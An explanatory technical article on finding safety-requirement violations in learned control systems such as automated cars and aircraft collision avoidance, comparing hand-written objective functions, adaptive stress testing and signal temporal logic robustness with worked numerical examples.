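# Objective functions and temporal logic specifications as safety requirements for falsifying learned systems

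## What is falsification, and what does it need from a requirement?

Falsification tests a safety-critical system by searching, usually in a simulator, for one scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft, robots and other machines controlled by software. Many of these machines now use neural networks, for example to recognise pedestrians in camera images or to choose steering commands.

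A simulator cannot check a requirement written in ordinary English, so someone has to encode it first. One way is to define a quantity by hand, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian, for the search to minimize. The other is to write the requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute the formula's robustness, a number that measures how far a simulated run is from breaking the requirement. The same search can minimize either number.

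### The falsification problem

The system under test is the controller, vehicle or robot whose safety is in question. It includes any learned components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training. A disturbance is whatever the search may choose: initial conditions, inputs, sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users. The simulator turns a disturbance x into a trajectory f(x), the record of all signals over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use ψ for the requirement, understood as the set of trajectories that satisfy it, and state the problem in one line:

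find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

A disturbance that solves the falsification problem is a counterexample. The function f covers the system under test and its surroundings, because a requirement such as "do not hit a pedestrian" involves both the car and the pedestrian.

Take a car that approaches a crossing at 8 m/s. Its pedestrian detector is a neural network, and the car brakes according to the detector's output. A pedestrian steps out when the front bumper is 20.4 m away. One simulation gives this trajectory, in which each braking value holds for the following second:

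| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The car rolls on for a second and covers 8 m, brakes gently over the next 7 m, then brakes hard and stops after another 3 m. It stops 2.4 m short of the pedestrian, so the requirement holds. Suppose the pedestrian steps out δ seconds later and the car brakes in exactly the same way. The car is then 8δ metres closer from the start, so the final gap is 2.4 − 8δ metres. With any delay beyond 0.3 s, the car reaches the pedestrian before stopping, so a delay of 0.4 s is a counterexample.

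In that calculation, the braking was given. In a car with a learned detector, a later step changes every camera image, and the network may respond sooner, later or not at all, so the practical way to find out is to run the simulation.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a search of this kind on the software of a real automated car. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The disturbance consisted of three numbers: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

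Other disturbances are signals with a value at every instant, and tools usually reduce these to a few control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission, in which seven throttle values and three brake values define 50 seconds of driving. The search space is then a ten-dimensional box. Each point tried requires one simulation, so researchers in the field measure the effort of a search by the number of simulations.

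### Black boxes, proofs and probabilities

White-box methods use knowledge of a system's internals. Formal verification, the most demanding of them, works on a mathematical model and can prove that no disturbance leads to a violation. Black-box methods only feed in disturbances and record the system's outputs.

Engineers usually treat large learned systems as black boxes because verification methods do not scale to them. Corso and colleagues noted in 2020 that tools could verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition's task is also narrower than the one in the running example. A competing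 tool receives a network, a condition on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. The requirement in the example covers a whole loop, in which the detector's output sets the brakes, the car slows down, and the next camera image changes as a result. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also point out that for many practical systems the verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it in every case.

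Falsification requires much less. According to *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), it needs only the ability to run experiments on the system, in simulation or physically. A counterexample proves that the system violates the requirement in the simulator. However, falsification can't guarantee safety, because even a thousand runs without a counterexample do not prove that the next run will be safe.

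Nor does falsification yield a failure probability. For that, one needs a model p(x) of how likely each disturbance is in real operation, and the quantity of interest is

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

This is the average, over disturbances from p(x), of an indicator that equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A plain falsifier does not use p(x), so it may succeed by returning a very unlikely case, such as a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a lorry on black ice. For settings where such cases are unwanted, Corso and colleagues describe a related task, most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the counterexample with the largest p(x).

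Estimating P_fail takes many simulations when failures are rare. If the true failure probability were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no violation in N independent simulations, with disturbances drawn from p(x), would be 0.99 to the power N, which drops below 5% at N = 299. If the failure probability were one in a million, getting below 5% would take about three million simulations. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call direct sampling inefficient when failures are rare. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) observes that estimation also involves falsification, since an estimator that builds up a distribution of failures has to find some.

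The reverse does not hold. A falsifier picks disturbances to cause failures, not in proportion to p(x), so the calculation with 299 runs does not apply when it finds none. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists how much confidence such a result deserves as an open question. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find the same gap in the testing of automated cars, where it is still unclear when to stop testing, how much risk remains, and how far the simulator's realism affects the answer.

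Fremont and colleagues provide some direct evidence on realism. They repeated simulated test cases on a test track with the real car and a pedestrian dummy. In eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% stayed safe on the track. Eight runs are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they show that a simulated counterexample can, but does not always, point to a real failure.

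### Requirements that a finite run can refute

Every simulation ends, which limits the requirements it can refute. Computer science distinguishes safety properties, which rule out some "bad thing", from liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both. Let P be a property, σ an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite beginning and β any infinite continuation.

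- P is a safety property if, whenever σ violates P, there is an i such that σᵢ followed by β violates P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that α followed by β satisfies P.

"The car never hits the pedestrian" is a safety property. A collision happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can undo it, so the trajectory up to that moment is enough to show a violation. "The car eventually drives on after the pedestrian has crossed" is a liveness property. No finite trajectory is a counterexample to it, because a car that is still standing after 60 seconds of simulation might move off in the 61st.

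The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The car drives on within 10 s of the crossing becoming clear" is a safety property in the technical sense because a car that has not moved after 10 s has violated it permanently, even though the requirement has little to do with preventing harm. Somebody then has to justify the deadline, because a car that waits 15 s fails with a limit of 10 s and passes with a limit of 30 s.

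Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the strict reading of "until", "The car stays stopped until the pedestrian has left the crossing" means that the car must not move early and that the pedestrian must eventually leave. A simulation can show that the car moved early, but it can refute the second condition only if the requirement sets a deadline for the pedestrian to leave.

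### Why pass or fail is not enough

The simplest way to score a trajectory is pass/fail, say 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it does not. This gives all passing runs the same score, so a search that uses nothing else can only try disturbances at random. If one disturbance in 10,000 causes a violation, finding one takes 10,000 simulations on average, or about a week at a minute each. A faster search needs a score that distinguishes between passing runs.

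The transmission benchmark of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues shows how a pass/fail score loses information. Its simplest requirement is that the car's speed stays at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 in that window, while full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and breaks the requirement. A pass/fail score gives the run that peaked at 119.6 the same score as one in which the car never moved. The peak speed would have shown that the search was close to a violation.

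So the search needs an objective function c, a rule that gives each trajectory one number to minimise. Corso and colleagues state the condition that ties this number to the requirement:

c(x) ≥ ε if and only if f(x) ∈ ψ

Here ε is a fixed threshold, and c(x) is the score of the trajectory that x produces. The score falls below ε exactly when the trajectory violates the requirement. If this did not hold, the search could stop at a harmless trajectory that scores below ε and report it as a counterexample, or it could pass over a violation that scores ε or more.

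This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a useful objective. The pass/fail score meets it with ε = 1, but a guided search also needs the score to fall as trajectories come closer to a violation. In the running example, again with unchanged braking, delays of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 s leave final gaps of 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 m. These three simulations are enough to show that longer delays bring the trajectory closer to a violation, whereas the pass/fail score is 1 in all three. The smallest gap during a trajectory, or miss distance, is therefore a common objective for collision avoidance.

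The threshold condition determines which trajectories are safe but barely constrains the values that safe trajectories receive. Two encodings can therefore classify every trajectory the same way and still lead a search in different directions.

### How search methods use the score

A black box supplies no derivatives, so the common methods work from the scores alone. They differ in how much they make of them.

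Random sampling draws each disturbance independently from the allowed range, simulates it, and uses the score only to check for a violation. This makes it the natural baseline for guided search, since guidance helps only if the search needs fewer simulations than random sampling.

Nelder-Mead keeps a set of points, one more than the number of dimensions, so it keeps eleven in the ten-dimensional throttle-and-brake problem. At each step it replaces the worst point, typically by reflecting it through the centre of the others, and lengthens or shortens the move depending on the result. It searches for lower values and can get stuck in a nearby local minimum, so falsification tools use a version that restarts from new points.

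Simulated annealing proposes random steps. It always accepts a step from x to x′ that lowers the score c, and it accepts one that raises the score with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))). The search usually increases β as it goes on, so it accepts fewer steps that raise the score. For example, a step that makes the miss distance 0.8 m larger has a 45% chance of acceptance at β = 1 and about 2% at β = 5. With a pass/fail score, all passing runs have the same score, so the search accepts every step between them and becomes a random walk.

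Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, often a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried disturbance, and the next simulation tests one with a low predicted score or a large uncertainty. This suits slow simulators, although Corso and colleagues warn that Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of dimensions and samples.

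Reinforcement learning builds the disturbance one step at a time. It trains a policy, often a neural network, to choose the next disturbance, such as where a pedestrian steps, based on the current state of the simulation. The reward is typically the negative of the cost. This approach can handle long scenarios and randomness in the simulator, but it may need many simulations, and Corso and colleagues describe its training procedures as complex and sometimes brittle.

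## How is "do not collide" written directly as a number to minimise?

A hand-written objective for collision avoidance usually takes a quantity defined at every instant, such as the gap between car and pedestrian, and keeps its most dangerous value from the run. Engineers can choose from many such quantities, and the choice affects the search because two reasonable measures can rank two safe runs differently by how close they came to a crash.

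### Distance, time, braking and speed

Let g(t) be the gap at time t and v(t) the closing speed, meaning the rate at which the gap shrinks. Four common measures are:

- miss distance: the smallest g(t) during the run
- smallest time to collision: the smallest g(t)/v(t) over all instants at which the gap is shrinking
- required deceleration: the largest v(t)²/(2g(t)) over the same instants
- impact speed: v(t) at the moment of contact, or 0 if there is no contact

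Time to collision is the time left until contact if both sides keep their present speeds. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the measure to Hayward in 1972. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. Larger values of required deceleration and impact speed mean more danger, so a search minimises their negatives.

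In the running example, the car stops 2.4 m short of the pedestrian, which is the miss distance. The time to collision is 20.4/8 = 2.55 s at the start, 12.4/8 = 1.55 s after one second and 5.4/6 = 0.9 s after two. It is undefined after three seconds because the car has stopped, so the smallest recorded value is 0.9 s. The required deceleration peaks at 36/10.8 = 3.3 m/s² after two seconds.

The table compares this run with two others. In one, the pedestrian steps out 0.4 s later and the car hits them. In the other, a car approaches a pedestrian at 1 m/s from 3.5 m away, brakes gently during the third second and stops 1 m short. The last row gives the average of the gaps at the four recorded instants.

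| Measure | Running example | Pedestrian 0.4 s later | Creeping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss distance (m) | 2.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smallest time to collision (s) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Required deceleration (m/s²) | 3.3 | no upper limit | 0.3 |
| Impact speed (m/s) | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Average gap (m) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

Miss distance ranks the creeping car as closer to a crash than the running example, while time to collision and required deceleration give the opposite ranking. The better ranking for guiding a search depends on what the search can change. If it controls when the pedestrian steps out, the running example is closer to failure, because it needs only an extra 0.3 s to produce a crash and the creeping car needs an extra 1 s. If it controls where the pedestrian stands, the creeping car is closer, because the pedestrian has to move only 1 m, compared with 2.4 m in the running example.

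Each measure also leaves something out. Miss distance does not include speed, so a car that passes 1 m from a pedestrian scores the same at walking pace and at 50 km/h. Time to collision is undefined while the gap is constant, so a car driving 3 m behind a lorry at the same speed does not register as dangerous. Required deceleration does not account for steering. Impact speed is 0 for every safe run, so on its own it guides the search no better than a pass/fail score.

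Impact speed is more useful when combined with miss distance. An objective can equal the miss distance for safe runs and the negative of the impact speed for collisions. It falls from 2.4 in the running example to −3.1 with a delay of 0.4 s and −5.4 with a delay of 0.6 s, so the search can continue towards more severe crashes after it finds the first.

Time to collision and required deceleration both depend on a prediction of how road users will move. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, warns that a measure becomes less valid outside the type of scenario it was made for. Time to collision suits a car following another in its lane, but at a crossing it also needs a rule for deciding whether the two paths will meet.

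Some evidence suggests that distance alone is a weak guide. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ranked moments of a drive for closer testing, once by proximity to other vehicles and once by a broader estimate of risk. Ranking by risk led to more collisions per moment tested on both driving systems, although ranking by proximity sometimes led to slightly more in total.

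### Weighted sums and broken thresholds

Because every measure leaves something out, many tools add several together:

c = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m is a measure and each w is a fixed positive weight. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) combines four measures in this way: time to collision, minimum distance, the shortfall from a safe following distance, and the time that passes before a collision. It normalises them first because seconds and metres are not directly comparable.

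A sum can give a near miss a better score than a real violation if one of its terms does not reach its best value in a collision. Average distance is such a term, because a brief collision may barely change the average. *SafePlanner* (2026), a testing tool for the planning software of automated cars, uses the average distance to another vehicle during the scenario, along with the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading. In the table, the average gap is 7.2 m for the collision and 2.1 m for the harmless creeping car.

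Suppose an objective adds w times the average gap to the miss distance. The collision then scores 0 + 7.15w and the creeping car scores 1 + 2.125w, so the collision has the lower score only when w is below about 0.2. With a larger weight, the search gets lower scores by making cars creep up to pedestrians and stop. No threshold ε can then separate safe runs from violations, because a safe run scores below a collision.

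Averaging over events causes a similar problem. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) maximises a score based on "conflict times", where a shorter time means a collision is more likely. The score adds the average of t_c − Δt over all conflicts in the scenario to the value of t_c − Δt for the most dangerous one, where Δt is the conflict time and t_c is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3 s, a scenario with one conflict of 0.5 s scores 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Adding a second, mild conflict of 2.5 s lowers the score to 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, although the dangerous conflict is still there.

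A single distance can also break the threshold condition if no cutoff on it separates violations from safe cases. In aviation, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same time, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 400 feet apart meet this definition, but two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other do not, even though they are closer together. The quantity max(horizontal/500, vertical/100) avoids the problem because it is below 1 exactly when both separations are below their limits.

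The same issue arises with cars on a smaller scale. *Seeking to Collide* (2025) defines a collision as a straight-line distance below a threshold. If that distance is measured between the centres of two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the cars are touching at 4.4 m when one is behind the other, but at 2.5 m they still have a 0.7 m gap between them when side by side.

The practical remedy is for the simulator to detect violations separately and for the objective only to guide the search. A badly matched distance then cannot produce a false counterexample, though it can still misdirect the search. Many tools also add a large fixed reward for a collision so that no near miss can score higher than a collision.

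### Objectives for the most likely failure

Safety measures alone do not distinguish a common mishap from a freak accident. For most-likely failure analysis, Corso and colleagues give an objective with two stages:

c′(x) = c(x) if c(x) ≥ ε, and c′(x) = −p(x) if c(x) < ε

As long as the run is safe, the search minimises the safety cost c. Once a disturbance causes a violation, the score becomes minus that disturbance's probability density, so the search moves towards likelier violations. This works if ε is not negative, as with miss distance, because every violation then scores below every safe run.

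Their second objective uses one formula throughout:

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x)

It may be easier to optimise because it has no jump at the threshold, but the user has to choose λ. Suppose the pedestrian's delay δ in the running example has density p(δ) = 10·exp(−10δ), so short delays are the most common. The safe run without delay scores 2.4 − 10λ, and a collision with a delay just above 0.3 s scores about −0.5λ. If λ is larger than about 0.25, the safe run scores lower and the search settles on zero delay. With the two-stage objective, the search would settle on the most likely collision, which has a delay just above 0.3 s.

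Long scenarios also create a numerical problem, because the density of a whole sequence is a product of many factors. It can be as small as 10⁻¹⁸, which is negligible compared with a distance in metres or feet, so practical methods add the factors' logarithms instead.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing applies this idea through reinforcement learning. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which an agent chooses the disturbances and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows:

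- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, the negative of the miss distance, if it ends without one
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where x is the disturbance and s the current state

The step rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability density of the whole disturbance sequence, so a higher sum means a likelier sequence. The miss distance helps the agent compare attempts that end without a collision. Every collision earns the same R_E, however severe, so once the agent has found one, it can improve its score only by finding a collision with a likelier disturbance sequence.

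R_E has to be large enough that failures score higher than safe runs. For example, a hypothetical near mid-air collision with a density of 10⁻⁶⁰ scores −138.2 (the natural logarithm of the density) before R_E is added. A safe run with a density of 10⁻⁴ and a miss distance of 120 feet scores −9.2 − 120 = −129.2. The agent would choose the safe run if R_E were 0, but an R_E of 100 raises the collision's score to −38.2, so the agent would choose the collision.

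Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a statistical model of US air traffic. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The software was a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator and returned to earlier states by replaying the seeds that had led to them. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and spends more simulations on the branches that have scored well.

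The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. With the same computing time, direct random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the miss distance contributed. Measuring that would require running the same search without that term.

In one informative failure, three aircraft received conflicting messages from each other's systems and all got the same instruction to climb, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers knew of this weakness and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot swerved suddenly towards another aircraft. According to the study, these were even rarer than its model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots would receive. The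 "most likely" failure may therefore be unrealistic if the probability model is inaccurate.

A variant of the method compares two systems by running them in parallel. It reverses the signs of the failure and distance rewards for the second system, so the agent searches for cases where only the first fails. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 in which only TCAS failed.

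Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a rule-based driver model that reacted only to people already in the road. At each step, the agent chose two acceleration components for each pedestrian and four sensor errors. A collision earned 0, and a run without one ended with

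−10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and nearest pedestrian)

The distance is measured at the end of the run. If a pedestrian passes 0.2 m from the bumper and has walked 5 m away by the time the run ends, the agent loses 15,000 points. It would lose 10,200 if the penalty used the smallest gap instead.

The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. Its published step counts for tree search are the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, so the table shows them divided by 100. A reward closer to zero indicates a more likely collision under the study's scoring.

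| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near start | 4,910,000 | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, far start | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16,100,000 | 1,000,000 | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found the better-scoring collision every time. Its speed advantage is less clear than the paper's claim that it took under 1% of the steps, because a single tree search needed far fewer steps in the second scenario.

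The reward does not always favour the likelier disturbances. Each step in the driving study received a reward of −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the disturbance is from its average, in units like standard deviations. Under the study's normal distribution, however, the log-density falls by M²/2. Two steps with M = 3 reduce the total reward by 2.8, while one step with M = 0 and one with M = 8 reduce it by only 2.2. The reward therefore favours the second pair, although the normal distribution makes it about ten billion times less likely.

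The distance term is optional. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a general version with separate weights for the failure penalty and the distance. In one example, a neural controller balances a pole on a moving cart while the agent pushes the cart, and the distance is how far the final state is from the tipping angle or the end of the track. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) omits such terms for driving, which helps when nobody can define "close to failure".

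### Crashes that the tested car could not avoid

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third driving scenarios, because the pedestrian walked into the car's path. The search found these cases because its objective counted any collision as a failure. Excluding them requires a definition of fault, which is part of encoding traffic rules.

In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with a learned driving policy. They trained several versions of an attacking car on a simulated three-lane highway, each with a different reward, and generated 1,000 scenarios with each version. One reward was time to brake, the time left before the tested car must brake at full strength. The usual formula is time to collision minus v/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration. The paper prints a plus sign, which is correct only if a is negative.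 They counted a collision as invalid if another car ran into the tested car.

| Attacker's reward | Collisions | Invalid | Mean time from cut-in to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 290 | 68 (23%) | 0.49 s |
| Time to brake | 256 | 94 (37%) | 0.63 s |
| Required deceleration | 290 | 85 (29%) | 0.59 s |
| Safety regions | 287 | 17 (6%) | 0.75 s |

The last row is the paper's own proposal, which divides the road ahead of the tested car into a danger region, where even immediate full braking cannot prevent a collision; a boundary region, where a prompt reaction can prevent one; and a safety region. The attacker's reward depends on how much it overlaps each region, with extra weight on the boundary region.

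The paper's formula for the length of the danger region simplifies to v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the braking deceleration. A car is inside that distance exactly when the required deceleration exceeds a. A search that maximises required deceleration therefore gives the highest scores to crashes that braking cannot prevent.

Even the improved scenarios leave little time to brake. With the paper's response time of 0.3 s and maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², a driver who has 0.75 s can slow by only 1.8 m/s before impact. Under the time-to-collision reward, the driver can slow by less than 1 m/s. Many of the "valid" crashes may therefore have been unavoidable too, since crashes were classed as valid based only on which car ran into the other.

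Ghazal and colleagues tried to measure avoidability directly. One of their baselines was PAFOT, a genetic search that evolves traffic to reduce times to collision and distances. Against the driving simulator CARLA's built-in autopilot, about 80% of PAFOT's scenarios ended in a collision, but only 31% of those collisions counted as avoidable. Their own method, in which language models write the scenarios, reached 40% at a target speed of 60 miles per hour and 80% at 48. This method instructs the models to produce avoidable collisions, so the comparison reflects the objective as much as the search algorithm.

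The avoidability label is rough. A collision counted as avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before impact, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. If a car were hit from behind on an otherwise empty road, the collision would count as avoidable, even though braking would not have helped.

Several recent objectives add a term for plausible behaviour. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) rewards collisions but penalises unrealistic driving, using time to collision and required deceleration. *Learning from Risk* (2025) adds losses for vehicle motion and road geometry, and steers towards a particular kind of crash by minimising the distance from one car's front bumper to another's rear. These objectives are also weighted sums, so the weights determine which scenarios the search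 favours. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lets the user set the balance between danger and naturalness with a number from 0 to 1. The score depends only on danger at 1 and only on naturalness at 0, where a collision adds nothing to the score.

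## How is the same requirement written in temporal logic, and how does a formula become a number?

A signal temporal logic (STL) formula joins comparisons such as "gap above 2 m" with logical words ("and", "or", "not") and time words ("always", "eventually", "until"). Fixed rules assign each trajectory a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The engineer chooses the comparisons and the time limits but no weights. With a weighted sum, a trajectory that violates the requirement can score higher than one that satisfies it, but this cannot happen with robustness.

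### From programs to signals

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for describing how programs should behave. An LTL formula can require that every request eventually gets a reply, but not that the reply comes within two seconds, because LTL describes the order of events, not durations. In 1990 Koymans added time intervals to the operators, creating metric temporal logic (MTL). In 2004 Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL), whose basic statements are comparisons on real-valued signals such as speed.

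All three logics originally returned only true or false, so they lost the same information as a pass/fail score does. Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness for MTL on sampled signals in 2006 and extended it to continuous time in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009).

Donzé and Maler restated the definition for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). This min-max robustness is now the standard version, and the language-model falsifier of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues minimises it.

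### Syntax, meaning and robustness

A short grammar generates every STL formula:

φ ::= true | h(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and φ | φ until[a,b] φ

Here x stands for the values of all signals at one instant, and h is any function that turns them into a number. For "gap at least 2 m", h is gap − 2. The interval [a,b] counts seconds from the moment at which the formula is evaluated. The other operators are abbreviations:

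- φ or ψ: not (not φ and not ψ)
- if φ then ψ: (not φ) or ψ
- eventually[a,b] φ: true until[a,b] φ
- always[a,b] φ: not eventually[a,b] (not φ)

The table gives the meaning and the robustness of each, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h is 0 or more at t | the value of h at t |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
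| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| if φ then ψ | φ fails or ψ holds at t | max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every instant from t + a to t + b | smallest ρ(φ, t′) over those instants |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some instant from t + a to t + b | largest ρ(φ, t′) over those instants |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ at every instant from t to just before t′ | largest value, over all such t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′) |

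The constant "true" scores +∞, and so does a minimum over no instants. A strict comparison, such as "gap above 2 m", gets the same score as its non-strict version. The robustness of a whole trajectory is the formula's robustness at time 0.

Donzé and Maler's presentation makes the rules look less arbitrary by writing true as +1 and false as −1. "And" is then a minimum, "or" a maximum and "not" a change of sign. Robustness keeps these rules and changes only the value of each predicate, from the sign of h to h itself.

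The scores for "eventually" and "always" follow from their definitions. "Eventually φ" stands for "true until φ", and "true" scores +∞, so each candidate instant t′ scores min(ρ(φ, t′), +∞) = ρ(φ, t′), and the formula's score is the largest of these. "Always φ" stands for "not eventually not φ". The two negations change the sign before and after the maximum is taken, so the score is the smallest ρ(φ, t′) instead.

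Until needs an example of its own. Suppose the car in the running example should not brake needlessly: its braking must stay below 1 m/s² until the gap is below 15 m, which must happen within 3 s. The formula is (braking < 1) until[0,3] (gap < 15). Every recorded instant is a candidate for t′:

| t′ (s) | 15 − gap at t′ | Smallest 1 − braking before t′ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.4 | +∞ | −5.4 |
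| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.6 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12.6 | −5 | −5 |

The best candidate is t′ = 1, so the robustness is 1 and the car passes.

Published definitions of until differ in which instants they check on the left-hand side. Donzé and Maler's robustness, used in the table, leaves out the instant t′. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues include it, which brings in the braking of 2 m/s² at t′ = 1 and lowers the score to −1. Fainekos and Pappas leave out both t′ and the starting instant, which gives 2.6. The same run therefore fails under the second definition and passes under the other two, so anyone who moves a formula from one tool to another needs to check which definition each tool uses.

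### Three requirements on one trajectory

The running example had these values:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0 |

**Keep a distance.** The formula always[0,3] (gap > 2) has one predicate, with h = gap − 2. Its values at the four instants are 18.4, 10.4, 3.4 and 0.4. "Always" takes the smallest:

min(18.4, 10.4, 3.4, 0.4) = 0.4

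This is the miss distance of 2.4 m minus the constant 2.

**Brake at once.** The next requirement concerns the car's response: for t from 0 to 2, if the gap is below 15 m, the car is braking at 3 m/s² or more. In STL this is always[0,2] (if gap < 15 then braking ≥ 3). The predicate "gap below 15" has the value 15 − gap, and the "if" reverses its sign, which gives gap − 15. At each instant the score is the larger of gap − 15 and braking − 3:

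| Time (s) | Gap − 15 | Braking − 3 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | −3 | 5.4 |
| 1 | −2.6 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −9.6 | 3 | 3 |

At t = 0 the requirement holds because the pedestrian is still more than 15 m away. At t = 1 the pedestrian is within 15 m and the braking is 1 m/s² too weak. "Always" takes the smallest value:

min(5.4, −1, 3) = −1

The trajectory violates the formula although the car never comes closer than 2.4 m. The interval ends at t = 2 because the car has stopped by t = 3. If the interval included t = 3, the score would be max(−12.6, −3) = −3, and a stationary car would violate the formula.

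**Brake within a second.** A more lenient version gives the car one second to respond: always[0,2] (if gap < 15 then eventually[0,1] (braking ≥ 3)). "Eventually" replaces the current value of braking − 3 with the larger of the current value and the one a second later:

| Time (s) | Gap − 15 | Best braking − 3 within 1 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | max(−3, −1) = −1 | 5.4 |
| 1 | −2.6 | max(−1, 3) = 3 | 3 |
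| 2 | −9.6 | max(3, −3) = 3 | 3 |

The score is now

min(5.4, 3, 3) = 3

and the car passes. The intervals add up, so evaluating this formula needs 2 + 1 = 3 seconds of simulation.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) write in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most specifications in industry have the form "if A happens, then B must follow", where A is a trigger and B is a countermeasure, but they give no count.

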